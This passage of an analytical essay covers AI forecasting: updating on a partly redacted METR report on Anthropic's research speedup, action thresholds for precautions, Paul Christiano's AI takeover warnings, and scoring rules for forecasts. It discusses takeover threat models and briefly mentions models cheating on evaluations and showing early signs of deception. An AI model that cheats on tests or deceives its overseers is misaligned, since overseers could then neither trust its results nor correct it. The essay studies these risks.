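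Zvi would also have liked fewer redactions, but accepts them as necessary for getting the assessment at all. He suspects that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence does. METR found the hidden evidence more informative, but it may not all have pointed in the same direction. Readers who raise their estimates because they assume the hidden evidence is alarming are relying on a guess about what it contains.

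The most serious gap concerns bottlenecks. METR saw no major limit on algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more information and isn't confident in its conclusion. Forecasters who extrapolate the present pace depend heavily on this finding, and Anthropic removed the details that support it.

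### Updating on a report with missing evidence

Suppose a reader gives a 40% probability to the claim that Anthropic's pace has doubled. She thinks METR would publish a report like this 70% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false, perhaps because of faulty data or an unlucky choice of baseline. The report is therefore 3.5 times as likely if the claim is true. Her prior odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, so her new odds are 0.67 × 3.5 = 2.33, a probability of 70%.

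She then adjusts for the redactions. If outside experts could examine all the evidence and found no mistake, she would be reassured. Since they can't, she raises the chance of a false alarm from 20% to 35%. The ratio falls to 2, which gives new odds of 1.33, or a probability of 57%.

The redactions reduce the increase in her estimate by 13 percentage points, but it still rises by 17. Someone who dismisses the report because most of the evidence is missing is assuming that METR was just as likely to announce a doubling whether or not one had happened.

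She also has to recognize that METR's conclusion concerns well-specified tasks at one company, and that METR is unsure how far the gains carry over to broader work. Forecasting the automation of all AI research requires a further inference.

### How far forecasters moved

Lifland made the largest published shift, moving his forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027 alongside the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In the passages Zvi reproduces, Lifland and his co-authors call METR's report the biggest single source of their change, though they mention many others. They write that if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, wrote that the intelligence explosion now seemed likely to happen in 2027 "after all".

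Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Because she was interpreting the same evidence, forecasters shouldn't count her opinion as separate confirmation. Zvi changed his views only slightly, because he had expected most of this.

A three-year shift sounds enormous, but it can come from a moderate change in probability. Suppose the reader from the last example thinks that a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if Anthropic's pace has really doubled, and a 10% chance if it hasn't. Before the report, she gave the doubling 40%, so her overall probability was

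0.40 × 70% + 0.60 × 10% = 34%

If the remaining probability was spread thinly over later years, she might not have reached 50% until 2030. After the report, she gives the doubling 70%, and the same calculation gives 52% for 2027. Her median has moved from 2030 to 2027, although her probability for 2027 has risen by only 18 points.

If she discounts for the redactions and gives the doubling 57%, she gets 44%, and her median stays outside 2027. Whether her median falls in 2027 therefore depends on how far she trusts METR's judgment about the redacted pages. Lifland's actual reasoning involved far more than this. But when a forecaster's median moves by three years, readers should ask for the probabilities behind the change before deciding that the forecaster overreacted.

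### Should a foreseeable report change anyone's mind?

Zvi thought people who made large updates after METR's report from inside Anthropic had been careless and were now correcting a mistake they should have noticed earlier. He asked what they had expected the report to find. Anthropic had been describing the acceleration for months. Six weeks earlier, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, it had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and the figure of 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 was also public.

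His objection draws on a rule about probability. Before any evidence arrives, one's present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities one might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Take the reader who started at 40%. The chance that METR would report a doubling, as she saw it, was

0.40 × 70% + 0.60 × 20% = 40%

If it did, she would move up to 70%. If it didn't, she would move down to 20%, because the doubling would account for only 12 of the remaining 60 percentage points. The weighted average is 0.40 × 70% + 0.60 × 20% = 40%, her starting estimate. She can expect to change her mind, but not in a particular direction on average. If she is sure that next month's report will push her up to 60%, she should already be at 60%.

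The rule also limits how far evidence can move someone who saw it coming:

new probability ≤ old probability / probability previously given to the evidence

Suppose a person thought a doubling had a 40% chance of being real and a 90% chance of being reported by METR, perhaps because she expected METR to announce one regardless of the facts. The report can then raise her probability of a real doubling to at most 0.40/0.90, or 44%. As Zvi argues, such a person learns little from the report.

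But many people were surprised by it. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and Zvi acknowledges that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. He also reports that Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to benchmark trends accelerating as they did. Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to a theory of rapid acceleration that would produce this result 30% of the time, and 90% to slower theories that would produce it about 1% of the time. She would then give the result about a 4% chance, with three-quarters of that coming from the fast theory. If the result occurs, she should raise her probability for the fast theory from 10% to about 75%.

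Whether she should have held them is a separate question, and Zvi has a good point about it. The 1.7 and the 1.9 come from the same index and largely the same models, so someone who had taken the first number seriously should have changed their estimate only a little after seeing the second. Someone who had ignored the first number because Anthropic published it learned more from the second, since METR had now examined the underlying data and largely agreed. It was reasonable to give the company's statement less weight, but not to give it none. With a likelihood ratio of 2, that statement would have raised a person's probability from 40% to 57% before METR published anything.

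People who realise in November that they should have updated in September should still update. Zvi accepts this and says the late updates are probably "good and wise". These people should also look for the next piece of evidence they are ignoring because nobody has confirmed it yet.

### What makes private evidence count for more

Giving outsiders access helps most when they can find things the company would rather not publish. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and judged that the survey provided little evidence anyway. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Readers can give more weight to METR's agreement in November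 because they know it has objected before.

Disclosing redactions helps because readers can see where the gaps are. If METR had been unable to mention them, readers might have thought there was nothing more to report about bottlenecks. Evaluators could also state whether each hidden item raised or lowered their estimate. That would reveal nothing about how to train a model, and it would let readers check whether the company had mostly removed evidence for one side.

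A prediction registered in advance can be better than either, because nobody has to trust the evidence behind it. Anthropic already forecasts its future models' scores and has shown some of those forecasts to METR. It could give an outside organisation a sealed forecast to open when the model comes out. Suppose the index used to rise by 12 points a year. Over six months, it would rise by 6 points at the old pace and 11.4 at a pace 1.9 times as fast. If the typical measurement error is 3 points and the actual gain is 11.4, that result is about 5 times as likely under the faster pace as under the old one. This is stronger evidence than the reader above got from METR's whole report, although she would have to wait six months for it.

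Statements against a speaker's interest deserve extra weight, provided that the interest has been identified correctly. Just after filing to go public, Anthropic conceded that its eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstated the real gain. A company trying to impress investors had little reason to volunteer that. METR took a similar risk when it criticised the redactions, since, as it points out, it could lose access to companies in future. But McCandlish's agreement with METR is hard to classify, because rapid progress is good news for investors, awkward for a company with a safety threshold to respect, and useful to one whose chief executive is asking the whole industry to slow down.

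The most valuable addition would be the same study at a second company. If METR found a doubling at OpenAI too, an unusually slow period at Anthropic would no longer be enough to explain the result. If it found a speedup of 1.2, hiring or catching up would look like a more likely cause of Anthropic's doubling, because OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily. Such a study seems feasible. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the group's access to the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for an earlier study of risks. A study by a different evaluator would be better still, since two METR studies could share a flaw in METR's method.

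## How much evidence is enough to believe, publish or act

A second study like METR's would settle much of the question, but people have to make decisions before anyone does one. A reader deciding what to think, an editor choosing a headline and a minister deciding whether to halt a training run can need very different amounts of evidence.

Assigning a probability to a forecast requires no minimum amount of evidence. Anyone who has heard the forecast can give it 3% or 40% and adjust as evidence arrives. Stating it in public requires more, though how much depends on the wording. A forecaster who says "I give this 10%" and means it is being honest even if the evidence is thin, and should mainly explain where the 10% comes from. Someone who says flatly that AI will take over AI research next year invites people to treat it as nearly certain, so they should be nearly certain of it themselves.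 How much evidence is needed to act depends on the action's drawbacks and what it might prevent.

### The action threshold

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if a disaster were otherwise going to happen. If the disaster has probability p, doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L, so the precaution is worth taking when

p × L > C, or p > C/L

If C is 1 and L is 20, the threshold is 5%. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that nothing will happen should still take this precaution. If C were 15, the threshold would be 75%, and someone could refuse the precaution even while thinking the disaster more likely than not. If the precaution has only a 50% chance of working, the threshold doubles, from 5% to 10% in the first example.

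False alarms have a further cost, because people may ignore the next warning. Call that cost F. If people pay it whenever they take the precaution and no disaster was coming, the rule becomes

p × L > C + (1 − p) × F, or p > (C + F)/(L + F)

| Cost of a false alarm (F) | Threshold when C = 1 and L = 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 5 | 24% |

A precaution that works may also look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years repairing date bugs before the year 2000, little broke, and people still argue about whether the work was necessary. If the public can't tell whether a precaution prevented a disaster, it costs C + F whether or not the disaster was coming. With F at 3, this raises the threshold to 20%.

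The size of F depends partly on how the forecaster words the warning. At a threshold of 5%, nineteen out of twenty alarms that only just pass it will be false, so a sensible policy will look repeatedly wrong to anyone who heard "disaster is coming" instead of "one chance in twenty". Experts who privately put the chance of disaster at 10% but kept quiet would have trouble getting people to listen to them after it happened, which adds to L and lowers the threshold.

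People who argue about AI precautions often disagree about C more than about p. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) says the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little. She thinks a stopped industry would very probably start again, and she compares worrying that it wouldn't to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put it out in case one never gets warm again. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous forum poster wolajacy (2026) expects a pause to scare off investors and probably lead to an AI winter, a long period with little money or progress. Wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

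Suppose a pause does 1 unit of harm if it ends on time, and a permanent stop would also forfeit benefits worth 20 units. If the pause has a 1% chance of becoming permanent, its expected harm C is 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.2, and the threshold for pausing is a 6% risk of disaster. If it has a 30% chance, C is 7 and the threshold is 35%. Two people who both put the risk of disaster at 10% would disagree about the pause if one accepted the 1% estimate and the other the 30% estimate, and another benchmark result probably wouldn't settle the disagreement.

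### Does the cost of error belong in science?

The philosopher Richard Rudner made a version of this argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some poison, but we don't need to be as sure that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner concluded that scientists have to make value judgments to do science.

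Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, and can instead report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to make it. He argued that because a hypothesis can be used for many purposes, scientists can't assign a single seriousness to being wrong about it. For example, the claim that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus needs stronger support if the vaccine is for children than if it is for animals. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that reporting a probability already means accepting the claim that the probability is right.

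Heather Douglas made that answer more concrete in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about how many showed tumours. Misjudging a borderline slide could lead to needless regulation if they called it cancerous, or leave people exposed to a poison if they called it harmless. Pathologists make these choices before anyone calculates a probability.

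AI evaluators also have to decide which kind of error worries them more. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Evaluators who mostly fear overlooking a dangerous ability have a reason to count the attempts as successes, while those who mostly fear hype have a reason not to. METR published both results, which is about the best anyone can do.

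Jeffrey's advice suits AI forecasts well when people must decide how to act on the evidence. An investor, a minister and a student choosing a degree face different consequences if they are wrong, so a forecaster can't pick one threshold for all of them. They need the probability she actually believes. If she thinks it is 3% but says 15% because the danger is so serious, a minister who multiplies 15% by the size of the loss will count the seriousness twice.

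### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that policy should rely on estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate a probability: from how often similar events have happened, as insurers do for car crashes; from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids; or from someone's judgment. There is no record of events similar to human extinction caused by AI, and no adequate theory of it, so only judgment is left. Forecasters' track records can't show whether that judgment is reliable, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to have a record of predicting them.

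In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave about a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone chosen for unusual accuracy in earlier tournaments, gave about 0.4%. A government that takes a precaution when the risk exceeds 1% would act on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'.

Their objection matters less for other thresholds. A measure costing a thousandth of the loss is worth taking on either group's number, and one costing a tenth is worth taking on neither, so a government can often use the range without trusting any single estimate in it. A government that refuses a precaution because the probability is unreliable acts as it would if the probability were below C/L. The objection is also much weaker against forecasts of capabilities, because these come true or fail often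 enough for forecasters to build a record.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worry that regulators will wait too long for evidence. They recall that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research to put off regulation. AI companies also hold most of the evidence about their own systems and decide what to release, so regulators who wait for evidence that nobody has to produce may wait indefinitely. The three therefore argue that the first rules should make more evidence available, and they list fifteen aims for such rules, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

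When a company controls what the public sees, a lack of published evidence of danger is almost as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so the lack of evidence should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger. This doesn't show that the danger is real.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and nineteen co-authors, including Narayanan, argue that laws should reflect scientific understanding instead of hype, and should also speed up the supply of evidence. They favour more disclosure by companies, legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, and monitoring for harm after release. Casper and his co-authors want many of the same measures. Bommasani's group fears bad laws and Casper's fears endless delay, but they differ less over which laws to pass first.

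The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the report's chairman says that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year". The new evidence included early signs of deception and cheating by models. So some evidence does arrive with time, though in this case it arrived because models had already started doing what people were worried about.

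In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio calls even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" unacceptable. Taken as a general rule, this would justify any effective precaution that costs less than a hundredth of the loss. He was arguing for research into several technical solutions at once, which surely costs less than that, but a 1% chance wouldn't by itself justify a long halt to the industry.

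### What Christiano said

The warnings of November 2026 tested these standards of evidence in public. The most prominent came from Paul Christiano, the OpenAI board member who, as quoted earlier, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months. He co-invented the technique that made chatbots usable and used to run AI safety work for the US government. He gave three lectures in Toronto, starting on 9 November, and then a long interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

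80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) contains the text of the lectures. Christiano said his most important sentence was the one about "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military. He thinks it is reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but his definition doesn't require that.

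He gave most of his numbers elsewhere. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports two from September and one from the second lecture, and the last three come from Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026).

| Date | Event | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control | One year | None reported | 4% |
| September | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | None reported | 15% |
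| 9 November | AI takeover | None given | Companies build AI in the fastest, easiest way | About a coin flip |
| 10 November | Sustained acceleration of AI progress | None reported | None reported | About two-thirds, up from half two months earlier |
| 16 November | AI takeover | One year | None | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| 16 November | AI takeover | One year | Full speed, with no precautions that slow companies much | Significantly more than 10% |
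| 16 November | Superintelligence | One year | No slowing | Maybe a third |

His one-year estimate may hardly have changed in two months. In relative terms, 4% is closer to 10% than to 1%, since 10% is two and a half times 4% and 4% is four times 1%. If his estimate did rise from 4% to 10%, the new evidence had a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, and the move from half to two-thirds implies a ratio of 2. These are moderate updates, about what one might expect from METR's report and a few striking results.

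His numbers can also be consistent with each other. Suppose there is a 60% chance that nobody slows down, a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody does, and a 50% chance that people then lose control of it. Only the one-third is his estimate. Multiplied together, these give a 10% risk of losing control. If warnings like his raised the chance of a slowdown from 40% to 80%, and a slowdown prevented the danger for that year, the risk would drop to about 3%. A year without disaster would then be partly his achievement, although nobody could prove it.

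He also said that an AI accident was the most likely way for most people in the room to die. That claim covers their whole lives, not just the coming months. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada. For an AI accident to be a more likely cause of death than cancer, its probability would have to be more than 20%, because at 20% cancer would cause a quarter of the remaining 80% of deaths, which is also 20%. Someone could hold this alarming belief and still expect no such accident before 2035.

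### What a commentator owes the reader

This material was hard to report, and some journalists did it better than others. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, includes an event, a date and a number, though "about 10%" is firmer than what the board member said. The headline of Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, has no number, date or condition, so a reader can't tell whether the danger is this winter or in the 2060s.

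When people repeat a forecast, its conditions are the part they most easily drop. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, applies the coin flip to "the next year or so". Christiano had attached it to the most reckless way of building AI and had said that much of the risk lay further out. Sympathetic writers also drop conditions. Introducing the lectures for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin describes the risk as perhaps 50% without significant additional precautions, then talks about driving it down "from 50%". But Christiano hoped that the probability was already much lower than a coin flip, because companies wouldn't take the fastest path.

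Readers also need to know whether a probability comes from a model or from someone's judgment. Christiano said that he had no quantitative model and no reference class, and that any figure was somebody's subjective opinion. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) similarly says that there is no scientific way to determine such odds. This is right if it means that no formula produces them, but some opinions have better reasons than others, and a reporter can give those reasons.

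Christiano was moved most by AI's results on research problems in mathematics and computer science and by METR's report, according to the passages quoted in Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. In the lectures he added a test built from freelance jobs of about ten hours, on which the share of acceptable AI work rose from under 2% to around 40% in a year. He believes that AI advanced mathematics more in October than people had in the previous decade, and asks what would happen if machine learning went the same way. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he grants that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power, which are both good reasons to expect a smaller jump. However, Mother Jones pointed out that OpenAI, using richer data than METR could publish about Anthropic,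 found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress.

The same article mentions that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, who has given a similar warning. Their views may well be right, but readers shouldn't count them as two independent opinions.

Dissenters need the same care, because they are often answering a different question. Gary Marcus told Business Insider, before these lectures, that he saw no credible short-term scenario in which humanity goes extinct (Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* repeats his remark next to the warning). He and Christiano could both be right, because a takeover needn't kill everyone. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees more directly. The near-term fears rest on a feedback loop in which AI improves AI so efficiently that years of progress happen in months without more chips. In *AI researchers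 debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives this loop a 10–20% chance over three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

The risk is considerable even on Erdil's more doubtful view. If the loop has a 15% chance of happening and would lead to a takeover half the time, the risk of a takeover is 7.5% over three years. That is above the 5% threshold in the first example, so Erdil could reject the forecast and still want the precaution.

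Finally, readers should learn what would count against the warning. A year without a takeover barely would. Someone who thought the risk was 10% expected such a year with 90% probability, and someone who thought it was 1% expected it with 99%, a ratio of only 1.1. Christiano's claim about sustained acceleration is easier to test, because evaluators can measure the pace of progress again within months. Put together, a short report might run like this:

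Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, thinks the risk that AI systems take control from humans by November 2027 is closer to 10% than to 1%. He calls any such number a subjective opinion and thinks the risk would be significantly higher if companies did nothing to slow down. His main evidence is AI's recent success in mathematics and a METR report on Anthropic, which kept much of the data private. OpenAI's own data show a smaller speedup. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts the chance of the feedback loop that Christiano fears at 10–20% over three years. If progress at the leading companies slowed to its 2025 pace by next summer, that would be strong evidence against Christiano's warning.

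This has fewer than 130 words, so lack of space is a poor excuse for leaving out the conditions.

### Plans for both outcomes

People who can't agree on the probability may still agree on a plan. Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence won't arrive in 2027, or if it assumes it will and has no fallback. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a workable plan on either of their forecasts. The sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

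The action threshold shows what makes such policies attractive. If a measure brings a benefit B whether or not the disaster was coming, it is worth taking when

p > (C − B)/L

If C is 1, L is 20 and B is 0.8, the threshold falls from 5% to 1%. If B is larger than C, the measure is worth taking at any probability, so people can decide to take it without agreeing on the forecast.

Better security at AI companies is largely justified even without a forecast of rapid progress. Christiano fears that a company that slowed down for safety would have its models or methods stolen and be unable to sustain the delay, but companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to protect their most valuable property from theft. The disclosure rules that both Casper's and Bommasani's groups favour would help regulators deal with fraud and cyberattacks even if AI progress stalled. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom)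 Is Stupid*, which distrusts claims of AI catastrophe, accepts that AI agents can do terrible damage without any will of their own. It expects useful remedies to be more readily available and less sweeping than people who predict catastrophe suppose.

The evidence is also strong enough to justify research on the feedback loop. The forum post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* discusses r, which measures how much AI software improves for a given increase in research effort. The speedup from AI improving AI would keep growing if r is above 1 and fade if r is below 1. Existing estimates fall on both sides of 1 and are based on poor data. Targeted experiments would cost little compared with almost any other precaution, and they could narrow the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo.

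Pauses are harder to judge. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms "right now" until they can protect their models and research secrets. If he is wrong about 2027, the amount of progress given up depends on how long the pause lasts. Zvi thinks it looks impossible to protect a model from a determined government if it runs on several companies' cloud servers, though a model kept inside one company has some chance. A pause until security is good enough might therefore last for years unless someone first defines "good enough".

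Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a unilateral pause in which one company stops training more capable models, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes if its rivals don't stop too. This would do little against a disaster six months away if the rivals carried on, but the company would lose only a few months of progress if the forecast were wrong.

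At the other extreme, Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal to stop training frontier models for perhaps ten years, by making only chips that can run approved models and can't efficiently train new ones. That would be a very serious mistake if the danger were small. It also isn't well suited to a danger due in 2027, because data centres are already full of chips that can train new models. The case for it has to rest on a forecast of risk over the whole decade, which is different from the forecast that newspapers covered widely in November.

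## Scoring forecasts that resolve within months

A forecast about next spring's AI models can be checked next spring, so it is much easier to learn from than one about the 2030s. But the result alone doesn't show how good the forecast was. If someone gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, she wasn't exactly wrong, because about three in ten such events should happen. She still did worse than someone who gave it an 80% chance, and scoring rules measure how much worse.

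### Two scores that reward honest probabilities

The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Scores closer to zero are better. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A forecast of 50% scores −1 bit whether or not the event happens, and a forecast of 25% scores −2 bits if it happens.

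Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but announces p. She should expect an average Brier score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, use this identity to prove that honesty pays. The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on what she announces, and (p − q)² is zero only if she announces what she believes. The logarithmic score has the same property. Counting hits does not, as one can see by supposing that she believes 70%:

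| Announced probability | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score (bits) | Share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.246 | −0.99 | 70% |
| 70% | 0.210 | −0.88 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.250 | −1.10 | 70% |
| 99% | 0.294 | −2.00 | 70% |

A forecaster scores a hit when an event happens after she called it more likely than not. If 70% of those events happen, she gets 70% hits whether she said 51% or 99%, so counting hits gives her no reason to report the probability she believes. If she also wants attention, she has a good reason to say 99%.

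The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when an event that forecasters thought very unlikely happens. Suppose one forecaster gave an event 1%, another gave it 0.1%, and it happened. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −6.6 and −10 bits, which reflects the tenfold gap between their probabilities. The logarithmic score is therefore useful in arguments about sudden jumps in AI capability, which are often about small probabilities.

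The drawback of the logarithmic score is that a forecaster who says 0% about something that happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can make up for that. If graders get 2% of the answers wrong, even a forecaster who is certain of every answer should announce 98%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting both scores along with calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often things happen.

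Calibration isn't enough. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated but has told us nothing. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true instead of one in ten, but she clearly knew more. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.0085, against 0.0099 for the first forecaster.

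### What a hit rate hides

Most public records of AI forecasts count hits anyway. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, closes with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing, 57% if they count half and 67% if they count fully. The ten predictions from 2025 included two hits and five partial hits, so the same three methods give 20%, 45% and 70%.

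Even with an agreed method, we can't tell whether 48% is a good hit rate, because the writers didn't attach probabilities to their predictions. As they point out, most of the predictions concerned unlikely events, and anyone could get a high hit rate by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. Suppose well-informed outsiders would have given each prediction a 20% chance, and the writers privately gave each one 50%. With partial hits counted as misses, the outsiders' Brier score would be 0.33 and the writers' 0.25, so the writers would have done much better. If the outsiders would also have given each prediction about 50%, the same 33 hits would show no special skill.

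A hit rate also treats a forecast that was a year early the same as one that was wrong. In 2023 the writers predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. They rightly marked it as a miss, and later said that spending had since passed that amount. The later outcome should be recorded beside the miss, as with Amodei's forecast about code.

The AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its eleven forecasts by 4 September 2026, and only one had come true. The site collects the loudest public predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about AI forecasters in general. In the one success, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The site credits him with predicting the win, but he probably didn't expect it to happen.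 He got the credit because he thought it more likely than the person he was betting against did.

### The Olympiad question

In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Google DeepMind's system scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly the gold-medal cutoff.

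Both groups considered the event unlikely, so both count as wrong if one counts hits. Their Brier scores are (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84, both very poor. The ratio of their probabilities is more informative:

8.6% / 2.3% = 3.7

The result was 3.7 times as probable on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. On this evidence alone, someone who had trusted the two groups equally on this kind of question should give the experts' view a 79% chance of being the better one.

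If no AI had reached gold level, the superforecasters would have gained, but much less than the experts did when one reached it. The superforecasters gave that outcome 97.7% and the experts gave it 91.4%, a ratio of 1.07. It would take about twenty similar non-events to offset the one event, because 1.07 multiplied by itself about twenty times gives 3.7. On the Brier score, it would take about seventeen.

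This is why someone who gives low probabilities to surprising progress can gain a little on many questions and then lose all of those gains on one. Such a person may still be a good forecaster. If the true chance of each event is 2.3%, about one in 43 will happen, and the small gains from the other 42 will more than offset the loss. Citing only the Olympiad, or only the questions on which the superforecasters were slightly better, leaves out part of their record.

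Paul Christiano, who gave the warning of November 2026, put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, against Eliezer Yudkowsky's 16% or more (*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano, 2022). He used the logarithmic score to work out in advance how much credit each would gain relative to the other. Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit, if none did.

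Christiano first wrote that if Yudkowsky won, people who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A commenter thought this was far too much and suggested about 5% extra, because neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano moved the sentence to a footnote and agreed that it was unreasonable as advice. He had tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in, which is too little evidence for deciding whom to trust about AI as a whole. Likewise, the 79% above applies to this kind of question, not to all forecasts about AI.

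### How little a short record proves

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions and one has a Brier score that is better by 0.02 on average. That is a worthwhile advantage, but luck makes the difference jump around from question to question. If they disagree by 15 percentage points about an event that is really a coin flip, the outcome moves the difference between their scores up or down by 0.15. With a standard deviation of 0.15 per question, the standard error after n independent questions is 0.15/√n. For the 0.02 to equal two standard errors,

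n = (2 × 0.15/0.02)² = 225

After 25 questions, the standard error is 0.03, which is larger than the advantage of 0.02. Even 225 questions may not be enough, because a forecaster with a true advantage of 0.02 will show a smaller one about half the time. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, who work for a company that runs a forecasting contest for AI agents, use a slightly weaker test than two standard errors. They calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a 0.02 advantage over a prediction market requires about 350 questions, and that an advantage of 0.01 requires about 1,400.

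Large differences in accuracy can also be noise. The State of AI Report puts its accuracy at 75% on predictions about industry and 38% on those about geopolitics, and concludes that it is better at predicting companies than governments. That may be true, but the scores cover only ten industry predictions and four geopolitical ones, and the 37-point gap is about 1.3 standard errors. The report also scored 67% on six predictions about policy, which concern governments too.

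The domain experts gained a lot from the Olympiad result, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between groups of participants over the 38 questions that had resolved. AI systems that make forecasts are just as hard to rank. The Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares them on a regularly updated set of questions. If Cassi AI, one of the leading systems, were only as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still score at least as well as it did 41% of the time.

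All these calculations assume that the questions are independent, and questions about AI rarely are, because scores on different tests tend to rise together. When every pair of questions has a correlation of ρ, n questions are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

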